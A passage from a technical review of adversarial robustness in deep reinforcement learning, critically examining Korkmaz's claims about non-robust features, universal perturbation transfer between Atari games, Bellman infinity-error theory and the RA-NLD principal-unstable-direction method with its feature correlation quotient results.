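Single perturbations also work on policies trained without rewards. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-arm policies that learn by copying demonstrations and take camera images of 84 by 84 pixels as input. A perturbation computed for one learning algorithm cut the success rate of policies trained with another by up to 88% when lifting a cube and by up to 100% in the hardest of three tasks. Some policies were less affected, including one built on a transformer, so the choice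 of model matters as well as the task. Neither Kalra and colleagues nor Tekgul and Marchal tested transfer between games, so only Korkmaz's own experiments support that part of Korkmaz's argument.

### Shifts towards one action

To test the third premise, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent took at each step of a perturbed run and the action it would have taken on the clean image. Among the steps where the two differed, Korkmaz measured the share in which the agent took one particular action or type of action.

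| Game | Share of changed decisions |
|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 0.708 |
| BankHeist | 0.380 |
| JamesBond | 0.345 |
| RoadRunner (two actions that both move left) | 0.279 |
| TimePilot | 0.185 |

If changed decisions were spread evenly over the alternatives, each action would receive about 6% of them in a game with 18 actions and 11% in a game with 10. The share in CrazyClimber is far above this baseline, and the share in TimePilot is somewhat above it. The baseline is easy to exceed, because agents use some actions much more than others and the experimenter chose the action after seeing the data.

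In JamesBond, the constant push towards action 12 shortened the agent's jumps and made one fixed direction much more harmful than a new one at every state. In CrazyClimber, a constant push left the agent stuck in a position that almost any other action would have freed it from. A high impact in these games therefore partly reflects how harmful it is to repeat an action in that game. A direction can be very harmful even if the Q-values are more sensitive to other directions.

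Korkmaz acknowledged that a real feature might not shift decisions towards any one action, because the same pattern can call for different actions in different states. But Korkmaz treated a clear shift as evidence of a feature, and this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the gradients are similar across states, adding the same vector to every image changes each action's Q-value by roughly the same amount in every state. The agent's decisions then shift towards the action that gains the most, whether or not the vector resembles anything useful in the game.

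CopyCAT, an attack described in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), exploits this. The attacker chooses any target action, including a bad one, and computes one mask that raises the average probability of that action over a set of recorded observations. The attacker then adds this mask to every image.

### What else could carry a direction between games

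Transfer between games is the part of the evidence that is hardest to explain with features of the games. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer between classifiers to networks learning similar non-robust features from similar data. They trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a sixth network. The better an architecture learned from these pictures, the more often the sixth network's perturbations fooled an ordinary classifier of that architecture. These networks were all learning the same task, whereas a RoadRunner agent and a BankHeist agent have seen no screens in common.

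The explanation could still hold if different games contain similar faint patterns, which is possible because they all run on the same console with the same coarse graphics. Korkmaz measured the visual similarity of games by comparing their screens' representations in a neural network. According to a summary published by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, this similarity did not predict how much harm a direction from one game did in another. The result rules out an explanation based on visible resemblance, but it is little evidence about faint patterns, which such a measure would probably miss.

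Korkmaz also found that in three of the six games, a direction from another game did at least as much harm as the game's own direction. In JamesBond, the direction from another game had an impact of 0.910, compared with 0.612 for the game's own. If the directions reflected features specific to each game, the game's own direction should usually do more harm.

The agents also use closely related networks, the same preprocessing and the same training code. To test whether architecture matters, Korkmaz computed perturbations on one double DQN agent and applied them to four variants. The impact was 1.0 for all four when the direction came from the same game, and between 0.966 and 0.995 when it came from another.

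However, this check covered only Pong, where almost every perturbation in the main experiment ruined the agent. The four variants also include only two architectures, with and without dueling heads, which differ only in their last layers. The variants otherwise differ only in whether they use prioritised replay, which changes how often training revisits each past experience but doesn't change the network. Tekgul and Marchal used one network design for all three of their algorithms, so their results can't separate the game's effect from the network's either.

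Recent work on image classifiers describes one way a network itself could create unstable directions. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by assigning the features directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference stays small on normal inputs, but an attacker can slightly change many unrelated features at once so that their effects on a target add up.

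*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up in which the best attack can be calculated exactly. An ordinary attack found perturbations with a cosine similarity above 0.92 to the best one. Attack transfer between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as their internal arrangements became more alike.

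On this account, the network and the data both contribute, because correlations in the training data shape the arrangement. It's unclear how much of this applies to Atari agents. An Atari network has at most 18 actions and several hundred units in the layer before the output, so the actions don't have to share dimensions there. Any interference would probably have to come from how earlier layers represent the screen, or from training using fewer dimensions than the network has, which Stevinson and colleagues found in some classifiers.

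### Stable optimal values and a fragile approximation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attributed non-robustness to the network's approximation of the Q-values. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, they argued that a small perturbation hardly ever changes which action has the highest optimal Q-value in a game, but can change which action has the highest Q-value in the network's estimates.

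Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a policy that is best against the strongest attacker in every state need not exist. Li and colleagues attributed this to a few exceptional states and excluded them with a consistency assumption. Let Q* be the optimal Q-values and ε the budget. The assumption is that for every state s and every s′ within ε of s,

the actions that maximise Q*(s′, ·) = the actions that maximise Q*(s, ·)

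They proved that if this holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy against the strongest attacker. The optimal policy sees s′ instead of s, but it picks an action that is best for both, so the agent still earns its full optimal return. No policy can earn more than that even without an attacker. The agent can therefore be robust without losing clean performance. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, so the assumption's plausibility matters more than the proof.

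Ordinary Q-learning aims for these same optimal values, so Li and colleagues had to explain why it produces fragile agents. Their answer concerns how training measures error. They constructed a decision problem with the following properties:

- For any average error δ, however small, some estimate Q has an average distance from Q* of at most δ and chooses the wrong action in only a tiny share of states, yet every state has an image within ε at which the agent chooses wrongly. The same holds for the squared error and every other finite power.
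- If instead the largest error anywhere is at most a small δ, such images exist only near a share of states of size about 2ε plus a term proportional to δ.

To illustrate the first result, suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1. Let ε be 0.01, and let the estimate be perfect except at 50 narrow spikes, spaced 0.02 apart, where it is wrong by 1. If each spike is a millionth wide, the average error is only 0.00005, but every state is within ε of a spike. The maximum error is 1, so a training method that minimised it would have to reduce the error at the spikes.

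Nobody can measure the distance to Q* during training, so Li and colleagues extended the analysis to the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. If the maximum Bellman error is small, the estimate is close to Q* everywhere, which a small average error does not guarantee. This guarantee is loose in practice, because at γ = 0.99 the standard bound allows the Q-values to be wrong by up to 100 times the largest Bellman error.

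These theorems show that a small average error does not guarantee robustness. They don't show that trained Atari networks contain spikes, and the linear arithmetic described earlier produces tiny margins without them. A more direct problem is that ordinary training measures error only on screens the game produces, which don't include perturbed images. Even if training used the maximum error over those screens, the network could still be wrong on every perturbed image. CAR-DQN, the training method Li and colleagues built on their theory, therefore takes the maximum over perturbed images too.

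### States where two actions are almost equally good

The consistency assumption is most doubtful near a tie between actions. Suppose the possible states form a range with no gaps larger than ε. If every state has the same best actions as all its neighbours within ε, then the same actions must be best across the whole range, because a chain of neighbours connects any two states. So in any continuous problem where the best action changes, the assumption fails for states within ε of the boundary. The decision problem in the theorem above has such states too, and even a perfect estimate there leaves a share of about 2ε of all states exposed.

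In 2024, Li and colleagues argued that such exceptions are extremely rare, because states with tied actions are almost absent from complex tasks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the assumption with a restriction on the attacker, who may now use only perturbations that preserve the best actions. This makes the theorem cleaner, but the claim that real attackers face almost the same restriction still depends on ties being rare. The proof shows only that every exceptional state lies within ε of a tie or of a jump in the optimal values, and Li, Zhang and colleagues treat the set of ties as practically empty.

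In Pong, by contrast, duplicate joystick actions leave almost every state with tied actions, so the proof gives no useful limit on the number of exceptions. The assumption can still hold, because it compares whole sets of best actions, and two equivalent actions can remain tied for best in both images. But while the ball is far away, nearly all actions may be equally good, and a small difference in the situation can change which ones belong to the set.

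Such exceptions reduce the return only slightly. If each optimal Q-value changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, an attacker can make the optimal policy take a worse action only where that action's Q-value is within 2Lε of the best action's. The total loss in discounted return is then at most 2Lε / (1 − γ), or about 0.8 · L with ε at 1/255 and γ at 0.99. A weaker and more believable version of the theorem can therefore replace the assumption about ties with the assumption that optimal values change slowly from image to image.

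Atari screens also change in discrete steps. When a ball or a car moves, some pixels usually change by many grey levels, so two different real screens are rarely within one grey level of each other. A perturbed image is then not a screen the game can produce, and the only sensible choice is the best action for the original screen. Li and colleagues illustrated the assumption with pairs of clean and perturbed screens from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner that show the same situation. For perturbations this small, they are probably right that a stable policy exists. The main exception is hidden information. Their agents start from the single-frame networks of Zhang and colleagues, and the best move in Pong can depend on the ball's direction, which one frame doesn't show.

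### What would separate the two views

The existence of a stable optimal policy doesn't refute Korkmaz. Ilyas and colleagues describe classification problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss produces an accurate classifier that relies on non-robust features. A game could likewise have stable optimal values and still contain faint patterns that ordinary training picks up. The disagreement is over whether the fragile part of a trained network carries information about the game.

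The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues would test this, but Korkmaz's study has no counterpart to it. An experimenter would record screens from a trained agent, perturb each one within the budget until the agent selects a randomly assigned action, and label the perturbed screen with that action. A new network with a different architecture would learn to predict these labels and then play the unaltered game. If it scored well above a random player, the perturbations would have to contain patterns useful for playing the game. If it played no better than chance, while an identical network trained on correctly labelled screens played well, the agent's instability would look more like the approximation error that Li and colleagues describe.

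A good score would not settle whether non-robust features belong to the game or to the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that relabelling works on photographs because adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of a network's useful circuits, so the new network could learn from the perturbations even if the original images contained no separate faint pattern.

Varying the game and the network independently would help answer this question. One set of networks would have very different architectures trained on the same game, and another would share one architecture but be trained on either Atari screens or unrelated images. Single directions found in each network would then be applied to all the others, with shuffled perturbations as the control. If the directions belong to the game, they should transfer between architectures trained on that game but not between unrelated kinds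 of images. If they belong to the network, they should transfer wherever the architecture is the same, even to images unrelated to Atari.

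## The principal unstable direction of a policy over an episode

Comparing networks in this way is easier if a single direction can represent each policy. An agent passes through thousands of states in an episode, and the change that would most disturb its choice differs from state to state. In 2024 Korkmaz introduced robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions (RA-NLD), which combines these changes into one principal unstable direction. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Ordinary networks meet this condition, so "non-Lipschitz" here means steep rather than unbounded.

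For each state the agent visits, the algorithm does the following:

1. It notes the action a with the highest Q-value.
2. It converts the Q-values into softmax probabilities π and computes J = −log π(a).
3. It computes h, the gradient of J with respect to the image.
4. It adds the outer product h hᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of h, to a running total.

At the end, the algorithm finds the total's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This vector has one entry for each value in the network's input, so it can be displayed as an image. Korkmaz collected the states over ten episodes. Korkmaz's workshop paper *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes two earlier algorithms for the same purpose.

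### Why the method needs a softmax

For a single state, Korkmaz's formal definition selects the direction that maximises the difference, after a step of length ε, between the highest Q-value and the Q-value of the original action a. This difference is zero until the step changes the policy's action. In the earlier worked example, the gap is 0.2 and d has an l2 length of 0.84, so the decision boundary is 0.2 / 0.84, or about 0.24, away. With ε at 0.1, the difference is zero in every direction. With ε at 0.3, the definition selects d, along which the difference reaches 0.84 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.052.

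Korkmaz replaces this difference with a smooth quantity, the cross-entropy between two policies. One is the greedy policy at s, which puts all its probability on a. The other is the softmax policy at a nearby image s′. The cross-entropy is

J(s′) = −log π(s′, a) = log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/T) − Q(s′, a)/T

where the sum is over all actions b, and the temperature T controls how strongly the softmax favours the best action. When T is small, the largest term dominates the sum, and T · J is close to the original difference. In general T · J is larger than that difference by at most T times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 18 actions and T = 1, the error can reach 2.89, more than 14 times the gap in the example. The argument therefore needs a small T, but the published algorithm applies the softmax without a temperature, which amounts to T = 1, and the paper gives no other value.

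RA-NLD takes the gradient at the clean image. Unless two actions tie, the original difference is zero at that image and every image near it, so the recorded gradient comes entirely from the smoothing and no longer depends on ε. As in the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues, the softmax serves only to compute a gradient.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, made a similar substitution in the console. Their program reproduces the Atari 2600's decisions exactly but computes gradients from smooth stand-ins, which they call surrogate gradients. One stand-in replaces a yes-or-no branch with an S-shaped curve of adjustable sharpness. A short distance from the point where the branch switches, the slope was largest at a sharpness of 6, smaller at 2 and smallest at 20, where the curve was almost flat. A surrogate gradient therefore depends on the chosen smoothing as well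 as on the machine.

### The gradient shrinks as the action gap grows

To differentiate J, start with the logarithm of the sum. Its derivative is a weighted average of the derivatives of the terms Q(s, b)/T, and the weight of each action is its share of the sum, which is π(b). This gives

∇J = (1/T) · [ Σ π(b) · ∇Q(s, b) − ∇Q(s, a) ]

with a included in the sum. The probabilities add up to 1, so the expression can be rewritten as a sum over the rivals only:

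∇J = (1/T) · Σ π(b) · (∇Q(s, b) − ∇Q(s, a))

This is the earlier FGSM formula with the temperature restored. If there is only one rival and its gap is g, its probability is 1 / (1 + e^(g/T)), and the length of the gradient is

‖∇J‖ = ‖d‖ / ( T · (1 + e^(g/T)) )

The table gives this length as a multiple of ‖d‖.

| Action gap g | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.450 | 1.19 |
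| 1 | 0.269 | 0.00045 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | about 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

When there are several rivals, each has probability at most e^(−g/T), where g is the gap to the nearest rival. The gradient therefore still shrinks exponentially once g is several times T.

States where the agent is almost indifferent between actions therefore get the most weight. This is partly sensible, since a small gap means a small margin. In Pong, however, flips between duplicate joystick actions can get nearly the maximum weight. The return-based definition that Korkmaz adopted in 2022 ignores these flips.

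The temperature T determines how strongly these states dominate. The outer product squares the gradient's length, so at T = 1 a state with a gap of 0.2 counts 2.8 times as much as one with a gap of 1 and the same d. At T = 0.1 it counts almost seven million times as much. Multiplying every Q-value by ten at fixed T has the same effect as dividing T by ten, so it could change the agent's principal direction even though the agent would act identically on every image.

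Temperature also affects the direction within a single state. For example, suppose a game has 18 actions, and the second-best action's Q-value is 0.01 below the chosen action's, while the other sixteen are 0.2 below it. At T = 1, the second-best action has a probability of about 7% and the other sixteen have 87% in total, so the gradient points roughly towards lowering the chosen action's Q-value relative to the average over all actions. At T = 0.01, the second-best action has practically all of the probability not on the chosen action, so the gradient points towards the boundary between those two actions.

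A policy can have a short gradient even when its margin is narrow. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes an extreme case, defensive distillation, a training method that makes the inputs to the softmax many times larger. Nearly all the probability ends up on one class, so the gradients are almost always zero and FGSM at first fails. An attack that uses the inputs to the softmax still breaks these networks. Comparisons of gradient length between two policies therefore have to account for the scale of their Q-values.

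### From many gradients to one direction

Let h₁ to hₙ be the gradients in the n states the agent visited. The principal unstable direction G is the vector z of length 1 that maximises

(1/n) · Σ (z · hᵢ)²

This is the average squared slope of J along z. It equals z · Mz, where M is the average of the outer products hᵢhᵢᵀ. Korkmaz proves that the maximum is at the top eigenvector of M, using a standard argument:

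- M is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, each of length 1. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are never negative, because each is an average of squares.
- Any z of length 1 can be written as c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1.
- Then z · Mz = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …, a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It can't be larger than λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when z = e₁.

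The algorithm adds the outer products without dividing by n, which doesn't change the eigenvectors. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, M has about 50 million entries, but its eigenvectors can be computed without building it. Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, study the same kind of matrix for engineering simulations. They note that a singular value decomposition of a matrix whose columns are the gradients gives the same eigenvectors.

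Korkmaz calls G the first principal component of the gradients. Ordinary principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, whereas M is "the uncentered covariance matrix of the gradient vector" (*Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*, 2026). Keeping the mean is the right choice here because if every state had the same gradient, subtracting the mean would leave nothing, even though all the states would share an unstable direction.

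The gradients h and −h have the same outer product, so opposite gradients don't cancel as they would in a plain average. G may therefore not be a good single perturbation of the kind Tekgul and Marchal computed. If the gradient is h in half the states and −h in the other half, G lies along h with a large eigenvalue, but adding a small multiple of h to every image would bring half the decisions closer to flipping and make the other half firmer.

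Squaring also gives long gradients extra weight. If one state in 100 has a gradient 20 times as long as each of the others, it contributes about 80% of the total squared length, and G mostly describes that one state. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) avoided this in a similar analysis of image classifiers. For each image, it took the shortest perturbation that changed the label and scaled it to length 1, so every image counted equally. Whether gradients are scaled this way matters for robustly trained policies, because their gradient lengths varied much more than those of ordinary policies in two of the three games for which Korkmaz plotted them.

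### How much of the sensitivity one direction carries

Each eigenvalue of M is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues add up to the mean squared length of the gradient. The share of the policy's sensitivity that lies along G is therefore λ₁ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The image of G is a good summary of that sensitivity if the share is 80%, but leaves out nearly all of it if the share is 3%. Even 3% would be about 200 times the average share across the 7,056 directions. Korkmaz reports neither the eigenvalues nor this share.

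In other fields, people check the eigenvalues before interpreting the eigenvectors. According to *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015), the practical rule is to find the largest gap between successive eigenvalues and keep the components above it. If λ₁ and λ₂ are almost equal, a slightly different set of states can rotate the top eigenvector to any angle in the plane of the first two eigenvectors. Two maps of the same policy could then look unrelated.

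Constantine and Gleich also worked out how many gradients a reliable estimate of λ₁ needs. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 7,056 pixels are not an obstacle. But it also grows with the ratio of the largest squared gradient length to λ₁, so a policy with a few very long gradients needs more states. Their bound assumes independent samples, but successive Atari screens are nearly identical, so ten episodes contain far fewer independent states than frames. In practice, they recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on gradients drawn at random, with replacement, from the original set. For Atari, it would make sense to draw whole episodes.

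### The feature correlation quotient

To compare two sets of states S and S′, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient. If G and G′ are the principal directions of the two sets and M is the matrix for S, the quotient is

Λ(S′, S) = (G′ · MG′) / (G · MG)

The numerator is the average squared slope in the states of S along the direction found in S′, so it can't be negative. The denominator is λ₁, the largest value this average can take along any direction of length 1, so the numerator can't exceed it. The quotient therefore lies between 0 and 1, provided at least one gradient in S isn't zero.

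A case with two dimensions shows what the number measures. Let M have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and let G′ make an angle θ with G. Then

Λ = (4 · cos²θ + sin²θ) / 4

At 60 degrees the quotient is 1.75 / 4, or about 0.44. At 90 degrees it is still 0.25, even though the two directions are orthogonal. If both eigenvalues were 4, the quotient would be 1 for every direction. It therefore measures the sensitivity in S that G′ captures, relative to the best direction, rather than the angle between G and G′. A high value can mean that the two directions agree or that the policy is about equally sensitive in many directions.

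The order of the two sets also matters. Suppose the matrix for S′ has eigenvalues 4 and 0, with its top direction 60 degrees from G. Then Λ(S′, S) is still 0.44, but Λ(S, S′) is cos² 60°, or 0.25. The quotient does not depend on the overall level of sensitivity. If every gradient in S became ten times shorter, the numerator and denominator would both shrink a hundredfold and Λ would stay the same.

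For a direction chosen at random, the expected quotient is the average eigenvalue divided by the largest. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, this is 0.625, so a score of 0.44 is below chance. With 7,056 pixels and a top direction whose eigenvalue is 10% of the total, the expected quotient is about 0.0014, so a score of 0.1 would be far above chance. Without the eigenvalues, readers can't tell how a published score compares with chance.

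Neuroscientists use nearly the same measure and compare it with a random baseline. Elsayed and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys as they prepared to reach for a target and then reached. Their alignment index is the variance of the preparatory activity that the top ten movement components capture, divided by the most that any ten components could capture. It was close to zero in both monkeys. For the baseline, they drew 10,000 random sets of directions from the space the neural activity occupies, because directions within that space overlap more than arbitrary ones do. The observed index was lower than this baseline, so the two sets of components overlapped less than chance would explain.

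As a control, Korkmaz uses the quotient between two runs of the same policy on unaltered screens, rather than a random baseline of this kind. This quotient measures how far Λ falls when only chance events in the game differ, and it varies widely between games.

### Reading the direction as an image

In Korkmaz's image of G for an ordinary Pong policy, the largest positive entries lie in the middle of the area where the agent's paddle moves up and down, with negative entries along its edge. With compression artefacts on the screen, the image highlights a similar area, but Korkmaz describes the signs as reversed. This reversal has no meaning, because if G is an eigenvector, so is −G, and the software may return either. The quotient is the same for both because it squares the slopes. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*,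 deal with a similar problem by comparing each map with both the other map and its negative, then keeping the higher similarity. Within one image, opposite signs show which pixels have to brighten while others darken.

The image also gives more weight to whatever stays in one place. Suppose half of each state's squared gradient lies on a fixed part of the screen and the other half follows the ball, which appears equally often in 50 non-overlapping places. The fixed part then produces an eigenvalue about 50 times as large as any one ball position does. The ball would hardly show up in G, even though the policy is as sensitive to it as to the fixed part.

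The gradient is, by definition, an accurate measure of how J responds to tiny changes in the pixels. Korkmaz also interprets these images as showing the reasons for the policy's decisions and the non-robust features it has learned, but this interpretation requires further evidence. Researchers have tested similar interpretations of saliency maps, which are images that mark the parts of an input that seem to affect a network's output.

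Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that rested on such maps, and only three came with any further experiment. They then tested three claims themselves by changing the game and checking whether the maps changed as the claims predicted:

- In Breakout, the gap that the ball makes in the wall of bricks lights up on the map, which suggests that the agent aims at it. When they moved the wall sideways, the gap lit up more in some positions and less in others, so the effect depended on the location and not just on the gap.
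- In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score lights up. They froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's results got worse by different amounts, while the map of the score hardly changed.
- Enemies near the player in Amidar seemed to light up more. Measurements found no such relationship, even when they moved the enemies on purpose.

They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them. Their agents were trained with A2C rather than double DQN, but one of their three kinds of map uses the same type of input gradient as RA-NLD, and the Amidar results were similar for all three.

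Huber and colleagues measured the accuracy of five kinds of map on DQN agents in four games. Starting from a fully scrambled screen, they uncovered the pixels in the map's order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's preference for its original action returned. When they scrambled the screen with random noise, randomly generated maps beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Some methods did better after the researchers changed the perturbation used to make the maps, so each map mainly described the response to one kind of change. An RA-NLD image likewise describes the response to tiny additions to the pixels and may not predict what happens if an object disappears. The researchers also found that a map of a Q-value mixes the value of the state with the advantage of the action. RA-NLD avoids this problem because J depends only on differences between Q-values, in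 which the value of the state cancels out.

Others have found such maps useful. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, judged plain gradients too noisy for debugging Atari agents. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, helped them find two programming errors in an agent that was already scoring over 3,000 points. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that maps can become a systematic way to study agents' attention patterns. A map can be less reliable when used to find a fault than when used to explain a decision, since the programmer can check the code afterwards.

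*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) provides the strongest support for looking at the top eigenvector. Across a variety of classification tasks, it found a correlation above 0.97 between the average outer product of a network's gradients and a matrix built from its first-layer weights. The top eigenvectors highlighted features that were relevant to the prediction. This makes it less likely that G is just noise, but it also weakens the reading of G as a map of non-robust features, because the same kind of calculation picks out useful features in general. A policy may be sensitive around the paddle simply because the paddle's position matters.

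Gradient maps are also hard to compare between ordinary and robust policies. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square in the other, with the digit at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The gradients of ordinary classifiers highlighted both the digit and the square. They attributed this to leakage from other images, in which the digit appears where the square is. The gradients of robustly trained classifiers highlighted only the digit. If Atari policies behave in the same way, their maps could differ after robust training even if both policies relied on the same objects.

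A direct test would be to add G to the agent's screens while it plays. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reports a similar test on an image classifier. A random combination of the top 100 directions, computed from one set of images, fooled the classifier on nearly 38% of a different set, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length. Korkmaz's 2024 paper reports no such test for G. The test would need to try G and −G separately at a stated perturbation size, use the second eigenvector and a shuffled copy of G as controls, and record both the score and the number of changed actions.

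## How attacks, image changes and chance alter the principal direction

Korkmaz computed the principal unstable direction for vanilla double DQN agents in Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner and Pong. Some runs used the ordinary screens, and in others one of four attacks or one of five natural image changes altered every image the agent received. Each set of states came from ten episodes under one of these conditions. Korkmaz compared the sets using the feature correlation quotient, which is the share of one set's peak sensitivity captured by another set's principal direction.

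### Two clean runs of the same policy

In the control, the quotient between two clean runs was 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong.

Most of the chance in such runs comes from randomness that experimenters add to the games. Besides sticky actions, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) lists random frame skips and a random number of idle actions (up to 30) before the agent takes over. Their effects depend on the game. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), idle actions at the start have no effect in Freeway. If Korkmaz's runs differed mainly in the number of idle actions, the two Freeway runs were nearly identical, and their 0.99 is little evidence that the direction is stable.

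In other games, the same policy can score very differently from one run to the next. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) reports scores from 100 games by each trained agent, played without sticky actions. In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q\*bert, the scores of one type of agent formed two clusters, and the average, about 2,425, was among their least common scores. These agents learn action probabilities, so some of the spread may come from random action choices, which a greedy double DQN agent doesn't make.

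Two nearly equal eigenvalues probably don't explain Pong's 0.49, because near-ties affect the eigenvector much more than the quotient. *Distributed Estimation for Principal Component Analysis* (2020) notes that even when a near-tie makes the top eigenvector impossible to identify, an estimate can still capture almost as much of the variation as the true eigenvector.

The same reasoning gives a limit for the quotient. Let M and M′ be the matrices of the two runs, G and G′ their principal directions, and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue of M. Let δ be the largest difference between the two runs in the average squared slope along any one direction. Then

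G′ · MG′ ≥ G′ · M′G′ − δ ≥ G · M′G − δ ≥ λ₁ − 2δ

The middle step holds because G′ is the best direction for M′. Dividing by λ₁ gives a quotient of at least 1 − 2δ/λ₁, so a quotient of 0.49 requires δ to be at least a quarter of λ₁. The policy's measured sensitivity along some direction therefore differs substantially between the two clean Pong runs. Ten episodes may be too few, and repeating the control with 100 would show whether the quotient rises.

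The low control also changes how to interpret every other Pong result. An image change with no effect on the policy's sensitivity would score about 0.49 in Pong, not 1. Under the Nesterov momentum attack, Pong and BankHeist have almost the same quotient (0.344 and 0.341), but Pong's is 0.15 below its control and BankHeist's is 0.50 below.

The control doesn't cover differences between separately trained policies. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that identically configured agents can perform very differently after separate training runs. Such agents might also have different principal directions, and we would have to compare them to find out how different.

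### Quotients under attacks and natural image changes

The table gives the quotient between each altered run and a clean run, with the control in the top row.

| Change to the images | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.992 ± 0.002 | 0.836 ± 0.012 | 0.765 ± 0.039 | 0.493 ± 0.039 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.950 ± 0.021 | 0.284 ± 0.023 | 0.162 ± 0.022 | 0.041 ± 0.041 |
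| Nesterov momentum | 0.787 ± 0.022 | 0.341 ± 0.024 | 0.383 ± 0.031 | 0.344 ± 0.020 |
| DeepFool | 0.687 ± 0.030 | 0.175 ± 0.044 | 0.535 ± 0.031 | 0.328 ± 0.029 |
| Elastic-net | 0.726 ± 0.059 | 0.309 ± 0.052 | 0.525 ± 0.078 | 0.105 ± 0.063 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.868 ± 0.027 | 0.310 ± 0.043 | 0.437 ± 0.033 | 0.168 ± 0.043 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.906 ± 0.237 | 0.388 ± 0.022 | 0.244 ± 0.020 | 0.493 ± 0.019 |
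| Rotation | 0.138 ± 0.008 | 0.295 ± 0.006 | 0.335 ± 0.005 | 0.136 ± 0.003 |
| Perspective | 0.301 ± 0.028 | 0.172 ± 0.031 | 0.331 ± 0.027 | 0.428 ± 0.020 |
| Blur | 0.266 ± 0.015 | 0.095 ± 0.013 | 0.250 ± 0.016 | 0.085 ± 0.008 |

Korkmaz does not define the ± figures. If they are standard errors, as in Korkmaz's earlier papers, 32 of the 36 altered results are below the control by more than 2.5 times the combined error. The four exceptions are:

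- Carlini–Wagner in Freeway is lower by about twice the combined error, which is borderline.
- Compression in Freeway has an error of 0.237, far larger than any other in the table. If this is a misprint for 0.0237, the difference is clear.
- Perspective in Pong is lower by 1.5 times the combined error.
- Compression in Pong scores the same as the control.

The order of the attacks by how much they change the direction varies between games. Carlini–Wagner perturbations barely changed the direction in Freeway but left almost nothing of it in Pong. Korkmaz observed that the maps of the direction under Nesterov momentum look most like the clean ones, and that in BankHeist the attacks rank in the same order by quotient as by map similarity (Nesterov momentum, elastic-net, Carlini–Wagner). However, those three quotients are between 0.28 and 0.34, and the differences between them are within the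 errors. Nesterov momentum doesn't have the highest quotient in Freeway or RoadRunner.

The attacks also differ in strength. Korkmaz kept the settings of earlier work, which were chosen to reduce the agent's return as much as possible, so the perturbations do not share a budget. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, κ was 10, which pushes the search well beyond the decision boundary. A low quotient may therefore come from a larger perturbation rather than a different kind of attack.

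Among the natural changes, rotation and perspective lower the quotient by moving everything on the screen. Even if a policy stayed sensitive to the same objects, its principal direction would move with them, and the quotient would fall because it is computed by comparing the two directions pixel by pixel. This effect should be strong in Freeway, where the chicken walks up a narrow column, and Freeway's quotient under rotation was only 0.138. Rotating the direction back before computing the quotient would correct for most of this effect. Blur doesn't move objects, so its low quotients need another explanation.

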